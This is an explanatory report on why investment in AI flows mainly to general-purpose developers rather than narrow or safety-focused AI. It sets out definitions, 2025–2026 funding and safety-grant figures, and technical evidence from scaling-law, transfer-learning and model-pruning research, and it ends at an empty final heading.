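# Why investment flows to general-purpose AI rather than narrow AI

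## What counts as general-purpose or narrow AI, and what needs explaining?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things that usually take human intelligence, such as recognising a face or translating a letter. For most of the field's history, a typical system did one job, such as playing chess or filtering spam. The largest AI companies now build systems meant to do almost any task a person can do at a computer, and most private investment in AI goes to them. Companies that build single-purpose systems receive much less, and tools designed for safety receive even less.

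People disagree about whether investment has to favor general-purpose AI. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, argues in Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* (2025) that controllable tools could deliver almost everything people want from AI. AISafety.info's *Why might people build AGI rather than better narrow AIs?*, a page on an educational site, gives the usual short reply that building a separate system for every task would be expensive and slow, so one system that handles many tasks is more attractive to build. That reply may be right, but it depends on what "general" and "narrow" mean, and people use both words loosely.

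### General and narrow

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI as models or systems that can perform a variety of tasks, rather than specialising in one function or domain. Its glossary defines narrow AI as AI that performs one specific task or a few very similar ones. The report's examples are ranking web search results, classifying species of animals and playing chess.

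General-purpose and specialised AI models differ first in how developers train them. A developer of a specialised model picks the task first. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a model that finds faults in components on a production line. The developer of a general model starts without a particular task and trains the model to find patterns in an enormous and varied collection of text, images or sound. The result is a foundation model, a large model that is trained once and that many people can then adapt to many uses.

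Protein models show how unclear the boundary between narrow and general-purpose AI is. In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, Aguirre classifies AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, as narrow AI. Bengio and colleagues count its successor, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because scientists can adapt such models to other tasks in molecular biology, such as predicting how proteins interact. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) cites a 2023 review that found no convergence among 28 academic and policy definitions.

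The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently. Under the rule of thumb in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) applied this rule to ESM3, a model that designs proteins. Training its smallest version took about ten times the threshold. But ESM3 generates proteins rather than language, so they concluded that it probably falls outside the definition, which they regard as a gap in the law.

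For questions about investment, field of use is the more practical boundary between narrow and general-purpose AI. A drug company cannot use a protein model for contract law, but a language model can help with both protein research and contract law. By this measure, AlphaFold and ESM3 are narrow, even though each does many jobs within its field.

General-purpose AI is already on sale, while artificial general intelligence (AGI) is still a goal, usually a system that matches or beats people at most economically valuable work. Bengio and colleagues define AGI as a hypothetical system that does so at all or almost all cognitive tasks. The essay *AGI is not a milestone* describes AGI as the explicit goal of companies like OpenAI, with no clear threshold to show when a company has reached it. Aguirre mentions leaked documents in which OpenAI's contract with Microsoft reportedly tied the term to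 AI that would bring OpenAI $100 billion. Two companies that say they are racing to AGI may therefore be building different things.

### Generality and autonomy

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by taking actions itself, for example by creating files or using websites, and not only by giving answers. The word often turns up next to "general", but the two properties are distinct. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate systems on both. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction, from 0 (the system acts only as a person dictates) to 5 (it needs no oversight at all). Generality runs from 0 to 5 as well, where 1 means a single speciality and 5 the whole range of human cognitive tasks. Each combination has a familiar example:

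| Combination | Familiar example | Nearest system that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated | Autonomy | Generality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow, advises | Chess engine that suggests a move | AlphaGo, a program that plays Go | 3 | 1 |
| Narrow, acts | Self-driving car | Waymo's car | 4 | 2 |
| General, answers | Chatbot without tools | ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 3 |
| General, acts | Agent that operates a computer | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 |

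The two language models were superseded long ago, but the pattern is still useful. The most autonomous of the four systems is a car that can only drive. AlphaGo is a poor fit for its row. It scores 3 because it chooses and plays its own moves through a whole game, but an engine that only advises a human player would score lower.

In practice the two properties tend to rise together. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes this correlation in an earlier, influential set of levels. Some of it may come from how researchers define the scales. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale, a level 1 system can do a single automated task and a level 2 system can do a range of them, so the two levels already differ in breadth.

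Demand for AI that works unsupervised is not by itself a reason to build general-purpose AI, because a system can be autonomous without being general. A company that wants to replace taxi drivers, for example, needs autonomy but not generality.

Tool AI is a system whose designers deliberately limit its generality or autonomy so that people stay in control of it. In Keep the Future Human's *Executive summary*, Aguirre describes AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and would keep tools away from that combination. Examples include a bot that bids in auctions (autonomous, but not general or very capable), a small language model (general, but neither autonomous nor very capable) and AlphaGo (capable, but narrow). A tool in this sense can be quite general, but it needs human involvement in the important decisions. Where it acts alone, it needs a guarantee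 that few AI products have: a number for the probability of failure and a reason to believe that number.

### A medical assistant, narrow on top and general underneath

A hypothetical start-up sells hospitals an assistant that summarises patient records and drafts discharge letters. It is an application company, meaning one that sells a product for a particular use. Like many such companies, it has not trained a foundation model and instead pays another company for access to one.

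Whether the assistant is narrow depends on whether one looks at the model or the system. A model is the trained program that turns inputs into outputs. A system is one or more models plus whatever makes them usable. Bengio and colleagues give GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT, which adds a chat interface, web access and other components, as an example of a system. European law makes the same distinction. In the passage that *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The start-up supplies those components by connecting the model to the hospital's records, restricting what staff can ask, and perhaps training the model further on clinical text. The resulting product is a narrow tool for doctors, but the underlying model could also plan a holiday or debug a program.

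In a made-up example, a hospital pays a start-up $100 for an assistant built on a general-purpose model, and the start-up passes $30 of it to the model's developer in usage fees. Those fees help pay for the developer's next general-purpose model, which may improve the assistant. When an investor backs a "healthcare AI" start-up like this one, part of the investment also becomes revenue for a general-purpose developer. Spending on the assistant therefore supports both narrow and general-purpose AI, and an analyst who sorts spending by product will report more narrow AI than one who sorts it by the underlying model. The maker of a mammogram scanner trained from scratch on mammograms pays no such fee to a general-purpose developer.

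Adapting a model does not usually change who counts as its maker. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on the duties of a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, and few start-ups would use close to that much.

### Safer tools and safety tools

"Safety-oriented narrow AI" can refer to two kinds of product, which have different customers. The first kind is safer because it is limited. An AI system that reads mammograms may do serious harm by missing a tumour, but it will not write malicious software or talk a user into fraud. The hospital buys it to read mammograms and pays nothing extra for those limits.

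A safety tool exists to prevent, detect or measure harm, and its customers pay to avoid that harm. Examples are a filter that blocks dangerous requests to a chatbot and a test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The closest term in the glossary by Bengio and colleagues is "defensive technologies", which reduce the risks of another technology without modifying it. That definition is slightly narrower because it excludes a filter built into a chatbot, which is also a safety tool.

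A narrow AI system can still be dangerous if its field is hazardous. Qureshi and colleagues judged that the biological model ESM3 could ease four of the seven steps towards a biological attack, including design and weaponisation. They call this judgement subjective, and they cite other researchers who doubt that today's biological tools add much real-world risk. And a safety tool may run on a general model, as when one language model checks the output of another. Moving investment from general to narrow AI would therefore not necessarily increase spending on safety.

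### Some economics, with a bakery

Several of the explanations use terms from economics. Suppose a bakery buys an oven for $20,000. This is a fixed cost because it stays the same however many loaves the bakery makes. Flour, power and labour come to $1 for each additional loaf, which is the marginal cost. Each loaf costs $21 if the oven bakes 1,000 loaves in its lifetime, but only $1.20 if it bakes 100,000. This fall in unit cost as output grows is called an economy of scale.

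A bakery that uses one oven for both bread and cakes spends less than two bakeries with an oven each, and this saving is called an economy of scope. In AI, the trained model is the oven. Developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues, but the same model can then serve both programmers and lawyers. Each answer still costs money because it takes computing power, and "reasoning" systems, which work through intermediate steps before they reply, take more.

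Appropriability is the share of a product's value that its maker can collect as revenue. If a baker invents a better loaf and every rival copies it within a month, customers benefit but the baker earns little from it. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction, such as the sleep neighbors lose when the bakery's van wakes them at four in the morning. Safety tools produce positive externalities. For example, a filter that stops a chatbot from assisting an attack protects strangers who never paid for it, and the filter's buyer has no commercial reason to consider their benefit.

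### Three questions and six explanations

"Why does the money go to general-purpose AI?" combines three questions: why so much money goes to AI at all, why it goes to general systems within AI, and why so little goes to safety. A good answer to one can be useless for another. Aguirre points to the chance to capture a significant fraction of the world's $100 trillion annual output by automating labour. That would explain much of the investment in AI, but not the preference for general systems, because companies could pursue the same revenue with many narrow ones. Externalities help explain why safety gets so little money, but do little to explain why investors favour general systems over narrow ones.

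Six explanations compete, though several could be true together.

The technical explanation is that one broad model does many tasks better than separate models would, because what it learns from one task helps with others. According to AISafety.info, this approach is worthwhile only if the design scales up easily and breadth doesn't sacrifice too much skill at narrow tasks or require too much extra computing power. Evidence that general models beat specialised ones at specialised tasks with the same resources would support the explanation, while evidence that specialised models kept winning at those tasks, at lower cost, would weaken it.

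Costs and market structure might favour general-purpose AI even if a general model were slightly worse than narrow models at every task, because a developer can spread one large fixed cost over many markets. If so, a developer's cost per task should fall as it adds uses. The explanation would fail if adapting the model to each new use cost so much that the savings disappeared.

A third explanation is that a system that replaces a worker is worth more to an employer than one that assists the worker, because it saves the worker's wages, and that replacing many kinds of worker takes a general system. Evidence that customers pay far more for finished work than for help with it would support this explanation. One venture investor, writing in Fortune (2026), argues that tools that need supervision cannot compete with products that finish months of work in a weekend. The investor's firm has led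 funding rounds worth hundreds of millions of dollars for such products, so the investor is not neutral. The investor also writes that productivity tools had been attracting vast sums, which counts against any claim that only replacement attracts capital.

Rivalry alone could sustain the spending if each company builds general systems for fear that a competitor will build them first. A company that raised its spending after a rival's announcement, even though its own customers wanted nothing new, would support this explanation. Equally heavy spending by a company with no serious rival would count against it.

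Some critics see power as a separate motive, with founders and governments wanting control over an important technology as well as any profit it brings. Aguirre thinks power underlies the other motives. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, adds that talk of AGI lends the race a "veneer of inevitability", which gives governments an excuse not to act. Leaders who gave up large profits to keep control would be evidence for the power explanation, but it would be unnecessary if expected profit already predicted every investment.

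The last explanation applies only to safety tools. Buyers cannot easily tell whether a safety tool works, and much of its benefit goes to other people, so sellers struggle to charge for it. If that is right, sales should rise once buyers have a trustworthy test or a law makes someone pay for the harm. If buyers had good tests, bore the costs of failure and still did not buy, something else would be limiting sales, perhaps that the tools do not work well enough to be worth the price.

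## How much money goes to each?

OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop general-purpose AI, raised almost half of the world's venture funding for AI in the first nine months of 2026. (Venture funding is money that investors exchange for shares in young private companies.) Companies that make AI for a single field each raise much less, though together they raise tens of billions of dollars a year. Charitable funding for AI safety was well under $1 billion in 2025. The apparent size of these gaps depends heavily on how analysts classify companies.

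### The 2025 breakdown

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, gives a detailed breakdown by field. AI companies received $344.7 billion of private investment in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024. The total covers venture capital, private equity and similar deals for companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. Quid, the firm that supplied the data, sorts companies into 25 fields, including these:

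| Field | Private investment in 2025 | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI infrastructure, models, research and governance | $143.2 billion | 42% |
| Data management and processing | $31.6 billion | 9% |
| Medical and healthcare | $11.8 billion | 3% |
| Pharmaceuticals | $10.6 billion | 3% |
| Cybersecurity and data protection | $8.4 billion | 2% |
| Autonomous vehicles | $7.9 billion | 2% |
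| Legal technology | $3.8 billion | 1% |

The 25 fields add up to only about $309 billion, so the breakdown leaves out roughly $36 billion of the total.

The top row is a poor measure of general-purpose AI because it combines companies that train models with those that supply computing infrastructure or work on AI governance. A start-up that audits chatbots for safety could be counted in the same row as OpenAI. Stanford HAI advises reading the figure as a sign of growing investment in the foundations of AI, not as a measure of any one of those activities.

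*State of AI 2025* (2026), from the research firm CB Insights, uses a narrower measure and reports that developers of large language models raised $93.1 billion in 2025, or 41% of AI funding. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised $86.3 billion of that. The 41% is close to Stanford's 42% only by coincidence, since CB Insights' figures imply a total of only about $227 billion.

Narrow AI looks larger when its fields are added together. Eighteen of Quid's fields describe an industry or a use, such as medicine, law, retail or drones. Companies in those fields raised about $94 billion, almost the same as the language-model developers in CB Insights' data. Three general-purpose developers alone raised nearly as much. The comparison is rough because the two firms count differently. Still, it means that general-purpose developers probably did not receive most private AI investment in 2025, although they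 received the largest share.

Some of the $94 billion also reaches general-purpose developers as usage fees. Anysphere, which sells the coding assistant Cursor, raised $2.3 billion in November 2025. It was counted as an application company, but its product relied heavily on other developers' models. If companies in the eighteen fields spent a fifth of their new money on such fees (a made-up proportion), about $19 billion would go to general-purpose developers.

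### What changed in 2026

Start-ups across all industries raised $510 billion in venture funding in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025, according to Crunchbase data in SiliconANGLE's *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic raised $217 billion of that, or 43%.

Venture funding fell in the third quarter and spread across more companies. *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that Crunchbase's total dropped 25% from the second quarter, to $159 billion. AI companies raised $102 billion of that. The largest rounds were $5 billion each, for the data company Databricks and the general-purpose AI lab Safe Superintelligence, whereas OpenAI had raised $122 billion in a single round earlier in the year. A record 27 companies raised at least $1 billion each, together about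 a third of the quarter's total. Aerospace, robotics, data centres, chips and energy each attracted $10 billion or more.

CB Insights recorded the same decline in AI funding, from $237.6 billion in the first quarter to $149.5 billion in the second, according to its *AIming high* (2026). Its third-quarter figure was $103.3 billion, according to *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026), an article in the Russian business newspaper Kommersant.

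Over the nine months, CB Insights counted $495.5 billion for AI, including $132 billion for OpenAI and $95 billion for Anthropic. Three other model developers raised large rounds: xAI ($20 billion, according to KPMG's *Venture Pulse* (2026)), DeepSeek ($7.5 billion) and Mistral ($3.5 billion). Together the five raised $258 billion, or 52% of the total. So by late 2026 it was fair to say that most venture money for AI was going to general-purpose developers, although OpenAI and Anthropic had raised $227 billion of the $258 billion.

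Some of the third-quarter decline may reflect a change in where companies raise money. *GenAI funding falls in Q2 2026* (James, 2026) describes large AI companies moving from private funding towards stock markets and acquisitions. SpaceX, for example, bought xAI for $250 billion and later sold shares to the public. Money that SpaceX raises on the stock market and spends on xAI's models will not appear in venture data, so general-purpose investment could seem to fall while spending on the models rises.

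Data firms also disagree. CB Insights counted $495.5 billion in AI funding for January to September 2026, while the data firm Tracxn counted $383.5 billion, as cited in ETV Bharat's *India AI Funding Nearly Doubles To Record $1.6 Billion In Jan-Sep 2026* (2026). Crunchbase and CB Insights nearly agree on how much AI companies raised in the third quarter, but Crunchbase counted $159 billion for all start-ups and CB Insights counted $187.2 billion. AI's share of venture funding that quarter was therefore 64% by Crunchbase's count and 55% by CB Insights'. Trends within one firm's data are more trustworthy than comparisons between data firms.

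### Share of dollars and share of deals

AI's share of deals is much smaller than its share of dollars. In CB Insights' data for the first nine months of 2026, AI companies received 71% of venture dollars in 35% of deals. In the United States in 2025, they received 65% of the dollars in 39.4% of the deals, according to the *2026 Yearbook* (2026) of the NVCA, the American venture capital trade association.

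The difference comes from a small number of very large rounds. In the second quarter of 2026, rounds of $100 million or more made up 6% of AI deals and 89% of AI dollars. Stanford HAI counted 5,505 private investments in AI companies in 2025, of which 28 exceeded $1 billion and 4,464 were under $50 million. The average AI round in the first nine months of 2026 was $91.3 million, while the median venture deal across all industries was $3.4 million. The average is a poor guide to what an ordinary start-up raises, because one OpenAI round can increase it by several million dollars.

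Investors funded 3,499 AI companies for the first time in 2025, and only 311 of them (9%) worked on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Yet generative AI companies, old and new, received about half of that year's private AI investment. Generative AI is not the same as general-purpose AI, since a generative product can be as narrow as a tool for writing adverts. Even so, a typical new AI company is probably still fairly specialised. Since investors do back many narrow companies, the main question is why a few general-purpose developers can raise so much money.

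Companies that overstate how much AI they use also distort the investment figures. Silicon Valley Bank's *State of the Markets* (2026) estimates that two in five "AI" companies do this. It probably affects AI's share of deals more than its share of dollars, because much of the money goes to companies such as OpenAI that clearly are AI companies.

Self-driving cars cause the opposite problem. They are certainly AI but not general-purpose, so anyone who uses the biggest AI funding rounds to measure general-purpose investment will count money for self-driving too. *February was the biggest month in venture history* (Lazarus, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and the self-driving company Waymo took 83% of the $189 billion that start-ups raised that month. Subtracting OpenAI's $110 billion and Anthropic's $30 billion leaves about $17 billion for Waymo, more than twice what Quid recorded for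 all autonomous vehicle companies in 2025.

### Spending that venture data miss or count twice

Venture data leave out what companies spend from their own profits, such as what Google, Microsoft and Meta spend on their own researchers and data centres. They also leave out some spending on narrow AI. Google DeepMind developed AlphaFold inside a large company, and drug companies pay for much of their own AI research.

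Capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, gives some idea of the scale. Stanford HAI reports that Google and Amazon spent the most in 2025 and puts Google's spending above $150 billion. That looks too high, because Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors in October 2025 to expect $91 billion to $93 billion for the year. Even Alphabet's figure is about what all the developers of large language models raised from investors in 2025. Annual capital expenditure by the large cloud companies had more than doubled since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and they have announced much more spending. Google has committed $40 billion to data centres and AI infrastructure in Texas through 2027, and Microsoft has pledged $17.5 billion for India.

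None of this spending divides neatly into general and narrow. The same chips can train a language model one month and a protein model the next, and the data centre that houses them may also run email. Adding capital expenditure to venture funding would count some money twice, because AI companies use part of what they raise to rent computers from the cloud companies.

The double counting is worse when the cloud company is also the investor. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which then spends $7 billion of it renting that company's computers. Venture data record $10 billion of investment, but the cloud company has parted with only $3 billion on balance, before the cost of running the machines. NVCA estimates that about 30% of the capital American AI companies raised in 2025 circulated in roughly this way between large cloud companies and model developers. On NVCA's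 total of $222 billion, that would be about $67 billion. Since this money goes to model developers, removing it would shrink the general-purpose total while leaving most narrow fields untouched. The money does still buy real computing for general-purpose models, so removing all of it would go too far. (The reasons suppliers finance their customers belong with costs and market structure.)

### Money for AI safety

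The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from the charitable grants platform Manifund, tracks the main charitable funders. Its entries add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, though the 2026 figure is largely plans and estimates.

Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, accounts for $409 million of the 2025 total. This is $324 million from its AI fund plus $85 million from its fund for global catastrophic risks, which need not involve AI. Coefficient's grants database is also incomplete, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Manifund counts $1 billion for 2026, but Coefficient has allocated that sum to catastrophic risks in general.

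The other large entries for 2026 are similarly loose:

- The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, appears at $250 million. This is Manifund's estimate. The Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience", which includes defence against biological and cyber threats, but by November it had not published a list.
- Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, appears at $200 million, up from $60 million in 2025. The figure was a target on a hiring page that Longview has since removed.
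- Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, appears at $100 million, the most it expects to give across all its causes, including animal welfare.

Some money is counted twice. For example, Coefficient funds BlueDot Impact, which makes its own grants. Manifund thinks this does not change the overall picture much.

These totals leave out most public money, and the public programmes in the bulletin are small. The Alignment Project, run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, has a fund of over £27 million, some of it from companies and charities. AI Forge, an American government programme for university research on making AI reliable and controllable, offers awards of about $1.5 million each. The totals also leave out safety work inside AI companies, which could be large.

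They also exclude investment in businesses that sell safety tools. AI security accounted for more than one in three first-stage ("seed") investments in US cybersecurity start-ups in the third quarter of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (2026). Most of those start-ups are building ways to secure AI agents. Seed rounds are usually small, so this share of deals is a poor measure of how much money was invested.

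Classifying companies by how they describe themselves would make safety funding look much larger. KPMG (2026) calls Anthropic an "AI safety and research company" in reporting its $65 billion round, and Safe Superintelligence has safety in its name. Both are building general-purpose AI, so their funding belongs in that category, even though some of it pays for safety research. Safe Superintelligence's $5 billion round exceeded the $3.5 billion in AI safety grants since 2007 that Manifund's Trace database had recorded.

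### One ratio, several answers

For each dollar that charitable funders gave to AI safety in 2025, investors put about $160 into developers of large language models. The ratio rises with broader definitions of general-purpose AI:

| What counts as general-purpose AI | Investment in 2025 | Investment per $1 of safety grants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers of large language models | $93.1 billion | about $160 |
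| AI infrastructure, models, research and governance | $143.2 billion | about $250 |
| All generative AI | $170.9 billion | about $300 |
| All private AI investment | $344.7 billion | about $610 |

The first row is the best of the four, because the others include many companies that do not develop general-purpose models. The ratio depends even more on what counts as safety. The first row's ratio rises to about 190 to one without Coefficient's fund for catastrophic risks, and falls to about 10 to one if all $8.4 billion of investment in cybersecurity and data protection is counted as safety. But 10 is far too low, because much of that money protects ordinary computer networks.

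Safety grants will roughly triple in 2026 if funders carry out their plans. But AI companies raised 2.8 times as much in the first nine months of 2026 as in the same months of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic alone raised $227 billion in those nine months of 2026, about 120 times what safety funders expected to give in the whole year.

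## Why might one broad model work better than many narrow ones?

General-purpose developers may raise so much money because broad training produces better AI, even for narrow jobs. Models learn from examples, and many fields offer few of them. Little is written about claims for damaged ship cargo, for instance. A model trained on a wide range of text has already learned English, arithmetic and roughly how contracts work, while a model trained only on cargo claims has to learn all of that from those few examples.

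### Why a small dataset stops helping

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in its training text. Its loss measures how bad those predictions are, so lower is better. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They described the results with a short formula, called a scaling law:

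L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss.
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.
- D is the number of tokens in the training data.
- E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A and a determine how much a small model adds to the loss, and how quickly that penalty shrinks as the model grows.
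- B and b do the same for a small dataset.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) showed that the original constants fitted the data poorly, partly because the fitting software had stopped too early. Its own estimates are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658.

Now imagine one developer with 10 billion tokens of legal text and another with 1 trillion tokens of equally useful text. With those constants, the formula gives these losses:

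| Parameters | Loss with 10 billion tokens | Loss with 1 trillion tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 billion | 2.63 | 2.26 |
| 10 billion | 2.44 | 2.06 |
| Unlimited | 2.28 | 1.90 |

Making the model ten times larger lowers the first developer's loss by 0.20. Further increases in size can lower it by at most another 0.16, and the small dataset adds 0.46 whatever the model's size. Even an infinitely large model trained on 10 billion tokens would have a predicted loss of 2.28, slightly worse than a 1-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion. Its real loss would probably be higher, since the formula fits badly when a model has very few tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues' estimates imply that about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of computing power, so the best model size for 10 billion tokens is only about 500 million parameters.

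But the second developer is unlikely to have a trillion tokens of legal text. A general developer reaches that total by adding novels, recipes and computer code, and a model learns less about law from a recipe than from a court judgment. So the case for broad training depends on how much the other text helps the model with law.

### How much field data general training replaces

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) measured how much training on ordinary text helps a model learn the programming language Python. They trained a model with 40 million parameters on ordinary text and then on 300,000 characters of Python, about the length of a short novel. A model of the same size trained only on Python would have needed about 1,000 times as much Python code to predict it equally well.

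They fitted a formula to many such runs:

D_T = k × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

Here D_T is the amount of Python that the general training was worth, D_F is the amount of Python the model trained on, N is the number of parameters and k is a constant. The multiplier is D_T divided by D_F, which was about 1,000 in the example. Ten times as much Python cuts the multiplier by a factor of about 6.6, and ten times as many parameters raises it by a factor of about 2.4. General training therefore helps most when the model is large and the field has little data.

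Training on general text first can also do harm. With more than 100 million characters of Python, the smallest models did better when they trained on Python from the start. Hernandez and colleagues call this "ossification" because the earlier training seems to make the model less able to adapt. They also found that adding other programming languages to the general text helped less than they might have hoped, and they recommended training entirely on the target field where possible. They tested only Python, on models that are tiny by current standards.

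Later work supports both the value of general training and its limits. In image recognition, *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) found that performance on particular tasks depended most on the amount of general training data and only modestly on the amount of task data. But *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) includes a "transfer gap" in its formula, which limits how much general training can contribute to a given field. Once a model reaches that limit, more general data, such as novels and recipes, does not help, and the developer needs more data from the field itself.

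### Skills that depend on other skills

Broad training might also be necessary because some skills are very hard to learn without first learning simpler ones. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested this with strings of 0s and 1s. In each of four easy tasks, a network had to determine whether a particular set of four digits contained an odd or even number of 1s. The hard task was to do the same for all 16 digits.

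In one experiment, researchers trained 40 networks only on a hard task that involved a pattern across 16 digits, and none learned it within 2 billion examples. When they added four easier tasks to the training, 27 of 40 networks learned the hard one. This is probably because a network that can already do the easier tasks only has to combine their four answers, while a network trained on the hard task alone has to discover the whole 16-digit pattern at once.

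The hard task is narrow, yet the networks learned it only through broader training. Contract law may be similar, since it is difficult to learn without first understanding ordinary sentences. Michaud and colleagues warn that their task is contrived and that they do not know how strong the effect is in real tasks. They also point out that self-driving cars do not need to train on a broad collection of text. Driving produces plenty of its own data, so a driving model has little need for data from other fields.

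### The bitter lesson

Supporters of large general models often cite the essay *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), which concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Built-in knowledge helps at first, but as computing gets cheaper, methods that can use more of it overtake the rest.

Sutton takes his examples from the history of AI. Many chess researchers tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, but the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed the same course 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes with neural networks that learn from data.

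Chess, Go and speech recognition are all narrow goals. Sutton uses "general" to describe the method, so his essay doesn't argue against spending enormous amounts of computation on one field. A company that trains a huge protein model with little built-in biology follows his advice as closely as one that trains a chatbot. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) accept the bitter lesson in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* but still argue for specialised systems. They expect developers to need less and less knowledge of proteins, but think a protein system will still benefit from concentrating on proteins.

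It is unclear whether language models are a good example of the bitter lesson. ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* quotes a later interview in which Sutton called this "an interesting question", because the models use massive computation but also absorb a great deal of human knowledge. A chess program can generate as many games as it needs by playing itself, whereas people have to write the text that language models learn from. So a narrow system should need less help from other fields when a computer can generate and check its training examples.

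### Jobs that do not divide neatly

A narrow system also suits only a narrow job, and many jobs combine several kinds of task. To handle a home insurance claim, for example, someone reads a letter, looks at photographs of a damaged kitchen, checks the wording of the policy and writes back. A company could buy a separate tool for each step, but it would still need a way to choose the tools and pass information between them. If the letter mentions in passing that the kitchen smells of gas, the company might miss the warning because none of its tools was built to look for one.

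*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much dividing a job can reduce performance. The researchers split the work of solving problems from MATH, a set of mathematics problems, among AI agents that could only plan, carry out steps or check results. At first these teams solved 15.9% of the problems, while a single unrestricted agent based on the same model solved 51.9%. The agents then competed in a simulated market, in which successful agents multiplied and unsuccessful ones went bankrupt. The best run reached 57.0%, but the average was 43.9%, still below the single agent. Each restricted agent could also write only short answers, which probably accounts for some of the initial gap.

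Narrow systems have trouble with unfamiliar inputs too. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (Hasan, Oettl and Samila, 2025) reports that BloombergGPT, a model trained mainly on financial documents, beat the general model GPT-3 on financial tasks but did worse outside finance. GPT-4 then beat BloombergGPT on financial tasks. A specialised model's lead can therefore disappear when the next general model comes out. However, GPT-4 was larger and took more computation to train, so this comparison does not show that a broad model would beat a narrow one of the same size trained with the same computation.

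### Making a narrow model from a general one

A developer who needs broad training can still end up with a narrower model. The usual way to specialise a general model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on data from one field. This changes what the model is good at but not its size. Two other methods produce a smaller model. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a large one. In pruning, the developer deletes parts of the large model and then briefly trains the rest to repair the damage.

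To make a model that only had to predict Python code, Michaud and colleagues compared pruning a general model with about 1 billion parameters, distilling from one with 8 billion, and training from scratch. For a given final size and amount of training data, pruning did substantially better than either alternative. The comparison doesn't count the training of the general model itself, so it applies to developers who already have one.

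Deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least important for Python. This suggests the model has no separate Python section that a developer could cut out. In experiments with 0s and 1s, Michaud and colleagues often found that a network pruned to keep one skill could quickly recover another they had meant to remove. Extra training that penalised unnecessary connections solved the problem in that simple setting. The researchers did not check what else the pruned Python models could do. A company that wants a narrow model for safety reasons would need to check, because a smaller model may still have dangerous skills.

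Michaud and colleagues leave open whether a narrow model can fully match a general one. If a general model is mostly a collection of separate skills, a developer should be able to copy the useful ones into a smaller model. If its ability instead comes from a single way of reasoning that it applies to every task, narrowing the model could make it worse even at the task the developer wants to keep.

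Developers can also specialise a model during its general training. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), by researchers at DatologyAI, a company that curates training data, tested this with chemistry, music notation and mathematical proofs. Developers usually save a small field dataset for fine-tuning. The researchers also mixed it into the general training, where it made up at most 5% of the tokens. The resulting models needed 1.4 to 1.75 times less general training to match the usual approach in their field. On proofs, a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 3 billion that had seen the proofs only during fine-tuning. On chemistry, which is closer to ordinary web text, the small model closed only 23% of the gap with the larger one.

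Training the specialised model costs more upfront than fine-tuning a larger existing one, but the specialised model is cheaper to run. The researchers estimate that the savings cover the extra training cost after about 1 trillion tokens of use. A single hospital would take a long time to use that many, though a popular product might not. At least 95% of the specialised model's training was still general.

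### The case for specialising

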